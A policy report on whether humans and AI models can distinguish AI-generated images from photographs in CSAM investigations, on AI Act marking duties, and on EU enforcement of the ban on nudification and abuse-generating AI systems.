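In studies from 2025 and 2026, people tried to tell AI-generated images from photographs. Their accuracy ranged from barely better than guessing to quite high, depending largely on the pictures.

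In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users judged whether pictures from a set of 120 difficult cases were real or AI-generated. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) did better, correctly identifying 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. Their accuracy ranged from 99% for the easiest AI image to 32% for the hardest.

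*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the best result. Its 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits, with an average accuracy of 85.2%. Accuracy fell with age and was slightly higher on computers than on phones. However, two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-generated. If the trials had the same mix, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%.

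Tan and colleagues' study is the most relevant because it used the kind of pictures people submit as evidence, such as photographs of damaged cars and faulty goods. The researchers collected 200 real photographs and had six image generators each produce a counterpart to every one, making 1,200 synthetic images. They then showed each of 136 people without specialist training ten real and ten synthetic images.

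The participants were right 64.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic and 34.6% of the synthetic images real. They recognised 93% of the images from the generator that was easiest to detect, but only 48.5% from the hardest, which is no better than chance.

Slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 60.6%, presumably because people hesitated over the difficult images. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than speed, and when people said they were completely certain, they were right 82% of the time. An analyst who suspects that an image is synthetic should therefore also report how sure they are.

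Tan and colleagues also gave all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models that can interpret pictures. None labelled a real photograph as synthetic, but on average they identified only 44.1% of the synthetic images, and just 5.9% of those from the hardest generator. Their confidence ratings were also higher when they were wrong, which would mislead an investigator.

The people and the models tended to make different mistakes, which suggests that together they could do better than either alone. Adding more models would help less, because the four models tended to fail on the same images.

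### How far the results carry over

All four studies used lawful images, and none tested a hotline analyst or police specialist on CSAM. Researchers also test tools on lawful substitutes, and Mai and colleagues treat it as an open research problem whether good results on these predict good results on CSAM.

Specialists would probably do better, because analysts look at far more of this material than any volunteer and sometimes recognise a child or know that an event never happened. They can also enlarge a picture, which Tan and colleagues did not let participants do, and they can ask a colleague or compare the picture with others from the same source.

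Other differences suggest that detection may be harder in practice than in the studies. Participants knew that they were looking for fakes, and in Tan and colleagues' study half of the images were fake, whereas an analyst may see a hundred photographs for every synthetic image. Offenders may also use models that they have adapted to produce abuse material, and the output could differ from that of the commercial generators in the studies. Those generators all date from 2025 or earlier, and images from newer ones are likely to be harder to recognise.

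IWF's analysts, who see the actual material, have also found AI-generated images harder to recognise. The studies suggest that nobody should treat an unaided judgement about an image's origin as reliable, but they do not provide an error rate for hotlines.

### An illustrative example with 10,000 images

Even a low error rate can do a lot of harm when synthetic images are rare. The example below is illustrative, because nobody has published the error rates for CSAM that it would need. It uses IWF's finding that about 1% of the abuse images it recorded in 2025 were AI-generated, counts every other image as a photograph of a real child, and ignores altered images.

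Of 10,000 images, then, 100 are synthetic and 9,900 are photographs. If assessors made mistakes as often as Tan and colleagues' volunteers, they would label 35.8% of the photographs (3,544 images) synthetic and correctly label about 65 of the 100 synthetic images. Roughly 98% of the images labelled synthetic would therefore show real children.

Trained assessors with good software should do far better. The other rows of the table assume they misclassify only 2% of each kind.

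| Synthetic share | Error rates | Photographs labelled synthetic | Synthetic images labelled synthetic | "Synthetic" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lay volunteers' | 3,544 | 65 | 98% |
| 1% | 2% | 198 | 98 | 67% |
| 10% | 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 50% | 2% | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |

If 1% of images were synthetic, about two out of three "synthetic" labels would be wrong even with this much better method. Out of 10,000 images, it would wrongly label 198 of the 9,900 real photographs as synthetic and correctly label 98 of the 100 synthetic images.

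The AI models made no mistakes on the 200 real photographs Tan and colleagues used, but a model with that record could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would misclassify nearly 150 of 9,900 photographs.

These are counts of images, not of children. One child may appear in hundreds of photographs, and police could still find that child if assessors labelled most of them correctly. But if a child appears in only one known image and assessors mislabel it, police would have no other image to work from.

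If earlier classifications were right, hash matching reduces the number of photographs wrongly labelled synthetic, because assessors have to judge only new images. INHOPE said that 28% of the content its hotlines handled in 2025 was new. If software recognised the other 72%, or 7,200 of the 10,000 images, and all 100 synthetic ones were new, assessors would have to judge 2,700 photographs. With error rates of 2%, they would wrongly label 54 of them synthetic, instead of 198.

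How police should treat a "synthetic" label also depends on the share of images that are synthetic. If only 1% of 10,000 images are synthetic, treating every image as real gives police at most 100 false leads, while trusting the label could lead them to neglect 198 photographs of real children. Ignoring the label is better in that case. If half of the images were synthetic, treating them all as real would waste half of the effort, and a good detector would be much more valuable.

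The share of synthetic material varies, and the mix on a single seized device can be very different from a hotline's yearly total. For now, suspecting that material is synthetic is a poor reason to close a case.

### Marks that identify AI-generated content

An analyst could tell where an image came from by reading a mark that the generator left. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. The ban on abuse-generating systems also began on 2 December.

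In its July guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) explains that a provider must both mark the output and provide a means of detecting the mark. A hidden mark that only the provider can read is not enough. The guidelines name trusted flaggers, which include some hotlines, among those who should benefit.

Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the Commission, describes the main ways to mark an image:

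- **Metadata** is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as a note that an AI system generated it. It is simple to add, but anyone can edit it.
- **Signed metadata** adds a digital signature, which reveals later changes to the file or the note.
- **A watermark** is a hidden pattern in the picture itself, which software can detect but people normally cannot see.

Fritz found that no method works in every situation. Many websites, for example, remove metadata from pictures to save space or protect privacy. A signature shows who signed the information and whether it has changed since, but not whether it was true.

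A mark can be strong evidence that AI was involved, especially if it is a watermark or has a valid signature from a known provider. In an example from Mai and colleagues, the watermark on an image from a seized device also shows which model produced the image and, with other evidence, may help police establish whether the device's owner made or downloaded it.

An image that carries an AI mark may still involve a real child. Article 50 covers manipulated as well as generated content, and the Commission's guidelines count a mixture of human-made and AI-made material as synthetic. A nudified photograph of a real pupil could therefore carry the same mark as a picture of an invented child. Since unsigned information can also be false, an investigator should never rule out a victim because of a mark alone.

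According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers do not have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the original. This exemption helps because an AI label on a photograph that had only been brightened would wrongly suggest that the abuse was artificial. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, so lawful undercover images may have no mark.

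An analyst learns very little from the absence of a mark. Ordinary photographs have none, and neither do images from generators that predate the marking duty or ignore it. Some marks are lost when people copy and repost a picture. A provider that builds a system for producing CSAM is already breaking a more serious rule and has little reason to mark its output.

Openly released models leave another gap. The marking duty applies to open-source AI systems, but the Commission's guidelines say it does not apply to models and other components that are not themselves systems. The guidelines only encourage developers of these components to build in marking. Someone who runs a bare model at home may therefore produce unmarked images without any provider breaking Article 50.

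The absence of a mark is only weak evidence that an image is a photograph. Suppose 30% of synthetic images still have a readable mark when they reach a hotline, and no photograph has one. If 100 of 10,000 images (1%) are synthetic, 30 have marks and the other 70 are among the 9,970 unmarked images. The chance that an unmarked image is synthetic therefore falls only from 1% to 0.7%. If half of all images were synthetic, it would fall from 50% to 41%.

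Hotlines would also need a safe way to check images for marks. Sending a suspected abuse image to a provider's website could itself count as distributing CSAM, so analysts need software that runs on their own computers. Ideally, one program would recognise the marks of many providers. Article 50 requires compatible solutions only "as far as this is technically feasible", and until those exist, analysts may have to check the same image with several tools.

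## Who enforces the ban, and against whom

A provider that built a system to produce CSAM is unlikely to withdraw it voluntarily. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, are mainly responsible for forcing the provider to do so. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises many of the best-known systems instead.

### National authorities and the AI Office

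News reports tend to understate the AI Office's role. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, calls national authorities the primary enforcers, and Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes the AI Office as a coordinator. But the European Union's amending law makes the AI Office the *only* supervisor of the providers of two kinds of system:

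- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or group developed both the model and the system;
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The first group has a few exceptions, including some systems that law enforcement authorities provide. National authorities supervise these exceptions and all AI systems outside the group, apart from those that EU institutions use.

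Recitals 31 and 32, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, explain why enforcement is split between the Commission and national authorities. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models and very large platforms, so it can examine a model, the chatbot based on it and the surrounding platform together. If national authorities did this instead, the 27 of them might reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

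The AI Office has exclusive authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. National authorities therefore enforce most of the ban on use, even when the AI Office oversees the system itself.

| Who may have breached the ban | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Small nudification app based on another company's model | National authority |
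| Image generator from the company that developed its general-purpose model | AI Office |
| Chatbot built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| Chatbot on a small social network, based on another company's model | National authority |
| Unconnected business that uses any of these systems to make CSAM | National authority |

### A small app, a chatbot and a foreign provider

Suppose a five-person company in Portugal sells a nudification app based on somebody else's model. The Portuguese authority can act, and so can the authority in any other member state where the app is available. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, whichever authority acts gives the company at most 15 working days to correct the problem. If the company fails to do so, the authority can ban the app in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. For breaches of Article 5, the measure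 counts as justified if nobody objects within 30 days. The other countries must then restrict the app too, so a single authority could get it banned across the EU.

The app would probably stay under national supervision even if the company had trained its own model. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that only undresses people in photographs does not fit that description.

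Grok falls under the AI Office because xAI developed both the chatbot and its underlying model, and because the chatbot is built into X, a very large platform. The first reason also applies to the separate Grok app.

For systems built into very large platforms, recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits the "first point of entry". The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. But authorities can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X's answers in a DSA case revealed that Grok lacked safeguards, the AI Office might have to request the same information again under the AI Act, which would delay a case but not necessarily prevent it.

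A national authority that suspects one of these providers of a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The AI Office must reply within four months, but it only has to state whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. X restricted Grok's image feature about three weeks after launching it, so a four-month wait would be far too slow in a similar case. However, the AI Office can also act sooner or on its own initiative.

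The AI Act applies to a provider outside the EU that places its system on the EU market. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, an online offer counts as reaching that market if it targets users in the EU. Prices in euros and a German version of the website would be strong evidence of such targeting.

Enforcing the law against such a company is harder. The AI Office's inspectors can enter business premises only in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint an EU representative, but it does not require this of the provider of an ordinary nudification app. An authority may therefore have nobody in the EU to question or fine.

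### Investigating and stopping a provider

Market surveillance authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, buy a product under a false identity and order its withdrawal. The AI Office has the same powers, and the amending law sets out some of them in more detail. The Office's inspectors can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must obtain it.

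The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data and give access to its AI system. Access is especially important for general-purpose generators, because their legality usually depends on how well their safeguards work. Officials who test those safeguards could generate CSAM themselves, so they need the same "without right" defence as other testers. A regulator that normally deals with telephone networks or consumer goods may not have needed such a defence before.

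If a company offers commitments that would bring it into compliance, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case without a fine. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them. This could be the quickest way to get better filters on a general image generator whose filters are weak. It would not work for a system intended to produce CSAM, because no filter makes such a system lawful.

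The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the company's name and any penalty. Other providers could use these decisions to learn what counts as an adequate safeguard.

Enforcement also takes time because Regulation 2019/1020 normally gives companies at least ten working days to respond before an authority adopts a measure. Authorities can act faster in urgent cases, but a non-urgent order under a ban that began on 2 December would be unlikely before the middle of the month.

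### How large the fines can be

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 5 as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, "whichever is higher", which is correct for large companies. The percentage produces the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million.

For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), Article 99(6) of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million.

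The amending law introduced a similar concession for "small mid-caps", but it covers only the fines in paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 99. Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 staff and stay within higher financial limits. Fines for prohibited practices are in paragraph 3, so a small mid-cap that breaches the ban faces the same rule as a large company.

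| Illustrative company | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, turnover €20 billion | €1.4 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Small mid-cap with 260 staff, turnover €50 million | €3.5 million | €35 million |
| SME with 240 staff, turnover €50 million | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| SME with 5 staff, turnover €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |

Twenty extra employees can thus raise the maximum fine tenfold. The low maximums for the smallest businesses in the table are a more serious weakness. A nudification business with an annual turnover of €2 million could be fined no more than about 26 days' turnover. Read literally, the rule would set a maximum of zero for a start-up with no turnover in the previous year.

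For providers like these, an order to stop is a much greater threat than a fine. Member states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. Anyone who deliberately produces CSAM may also face criminal penalties, and the limits on double punishment apply if both kinds of penalty concern the same conduct.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores a binding decision. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so it could owe up to €2.7 million for each day it refused, or about €1 billion over a year.

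### Who can complain

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has breached the AI Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes an online form for complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, complainants can include public interest organisations and do not need a professional connection to the company.

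A complaint must describe the suspected breach in detail and name the country where it happened. The complainant can write in any official EU language and attach supporting documents. If the system is outside the AI Office's remit, the office tells the complainant and may, with their consent, refer the case to a national authority. Referral is useful because ordinary users can seldom tell whose model an app uses.

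The AI Office treats the complaint confidentially but requires a name and contact details, whereas most hotlines accept anonymous reports. A separate whistleblower channel accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. A teenager who finds a nudified picture of themselves may not want to give their name to a regulator. A hotline could complain in its own name and keep the teenager's identity out of the form.

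The hotline should not attach the picture. Sending CSAM to a regulator could count as distribution unless national law allows it, and nothing in the complaint tool's instructions provides such permission. The hotline can still supply useful evidence:

- the tool's address, with the date and time when an analyst visited it;
- the wording of its advertisements and instructions, provided that any screenshots contain no abuse imagery;
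- the number of illegal images that the hotline has linked to the tool, how it classified them and why it made the link;
- copies of earlier warnings to the provider and any replies, which may show that the provider failed to correct reported misuse;
- the reference number of the hotline's report to the police.

The police can keep the images while the regulator examines the provider. If both need to refer to a particular file, they can use its hash, which identifies the file without showing the picture. The complaint should omit details that could identify a child unless the authority needs them and the hotline may lawfully share them.

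The European Commission says individuals and organisations can also enforce the bans directly in court. The AI Act does not itself create a right to compensation, so what a victim can claim will depend largely on national law. Recital 16 preserves national remedies that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity. But suing is difficult if the victim cannot find out who runs the app.

### Readiness in December 2026

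Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. On 25 November 2026, a week before the ban began, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not done so, according to a press release from the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026).

The press release announced a letter from 81 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in the Green, Left, liberal and social-democratic groups. Lena Schilling and Kim van Sparrentak, two Green MEPs, had initiated it. The MEPs wanted the Commission to:

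- investigate from the first day whether nudification apps were still on offer, without waiting for complaints;
- extend its existing DSA cases against Meta to advertisements for such apps;
- open a new case over Meta's treatment of gender-based violence as a risk;
- threaten legal action against member states that had no authority;
- reserve money in the EU's 2028–2034 budget for enforcement and for victims, including hotlines and advice centres.

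The ban applies in Austria, Belgium and Croatia even if they have not designated an authority to enforce it. The AI Office can act there against the systems it supervises, and police can investigate crimes. But without a national authority, nobody can enforce the AI Act against small providers and business users. Any of the three countries could have designated one in the last week of November, but it is unlikely to have been ready to investigate on 2 December.

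Some of the other countries got ready only recently. Germany's law giving the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline, according to Schäfer, in *Bundesnetzagentur*. Köver reports that the regulator received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. The people in those posts must also enforce the rest of the AI Act, and few are likely to have experience with child abuse cases.

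The amending law requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but neither gives a number.

On 4 December, *Perversapps* (Peters, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable. This early count suggests that the threat of fines alone had not persuaded many providers to withdraw. Two days is too short a time to judge the authorities, because companies are given time to respond.

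### The requests to Google, Apple and Meta

On 2 December the European Commission sent information requests to Meta, Google Search, Google Play and Apple's App Store about the availability and spread of nudification apps on their services. It also asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

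These requests rest on the DSA, not on the new ban. The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks. Article 5 covers only providers and deployers, and an app store that lists another company's app is normally neither, so Stanciuc's claim that the ban applies "at every level of the chain" is too broad.

A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can open formal proceedings, which can lead to a DSA fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The request to Meta was milder than what the 81 MEPs had demanded a week earlier.

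As the Commission describes them, the questions focus on nudification and violence against women. They mention minors as possible users of the apps, but don't mention CSAM as something the apps could produce. The answers may still help protect children, because an app that undresses adults in photos can often be misused on photos of children. The answers will reveal less about tools that people find through forums or private messages.

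### Small and offshore sites

Measures against app stores will not affect a tool that has its own website and no app, which is the main doubt about the ban. The October 2026 policy brief by Shultz and colleagues supports this doubt with evidence from 200 websites. The sites are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU. Under the DSA, they must respond to notices about illegal content but do not have the stricter duties of very large platforms.

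The brief also points to the same problem with the General Data Protection Regulation. That law already requires many foreign companies that handle Europeans' data to appoint a representative in the EU, but authorities can rarely enforce this against anonymous or offshore operators.

This evidence is limited for CSAM because it comes from sites that target adults in public life. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of members of the European Parliament on sites already known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs. They found 50 politicians, 46 of them women, who were depicted in such material or otherwise associated with it. The brief does not measure where tools that produce CSAM are based, or what share of all nudification happens on small sites.

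European authorities are in a stronger position with CSAM itself, because most of the material that INHOPE's hotlines confirm as CSAM is stored on servers in the EU. But the server that stores an image may have no connection with the company whose tool produced it.

The reply to the doubt about offshore sites is that most commercial tools depend on other companies, and many of those are within reach:

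| Company | What authorities can already use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| App store | DSA risk duties if it is very large, and notices about illegal apps | Does not affect tools on their own websites |
| Search engine | DSA risk duties if it is very large | People can still visit a site directly |
| Hosting company | DSA notices and orders under national law | The operator can move to another host |
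| Payment company | Mainly its own rules and general financial law | No specific duty under the AI Act or the DSA |

Under Regulation 2019/1020, an authority can order the removal of content about a product from a website if nothing else can effectively eliminate a serious risk. If the operator ignores the order, the authority can require internet services to restrict access to the site. The AI Office has this power too. An authority could therefore have an offshore tool blocked in the EU without finding its owner, although it would first have to justify such a drastic measure.

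Intermediaries do not always stop linking to a site after authorities seize it. Google kept showing links to the deepfake website CFAKE after its seizure in June 2026. Shultz and colleagues found 47 of these links more than a month later, and searches at the end of September still returned results from the site for ten MEPs. They recommend that search engines automatically remove all results for a seized domain.

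They also want new legislation to require app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, which sell website addresses, to check whom they serve. This would help most with payment companies, which existing duties barely cover. Nudification apps earn millions of euros a year, according to the brief, so losing card payments could make many of them unprofitable.

Pressure on intermediaries would not stop all of these services at once. Köver describes some that provide the first few pictures free to anyone who signs up with an email address, and operators can look for other ways to take payment. Such pressure should work best against businesses that need a steady supply of new customers. It has little effect on openly released models that people share for free and run on their own computers.
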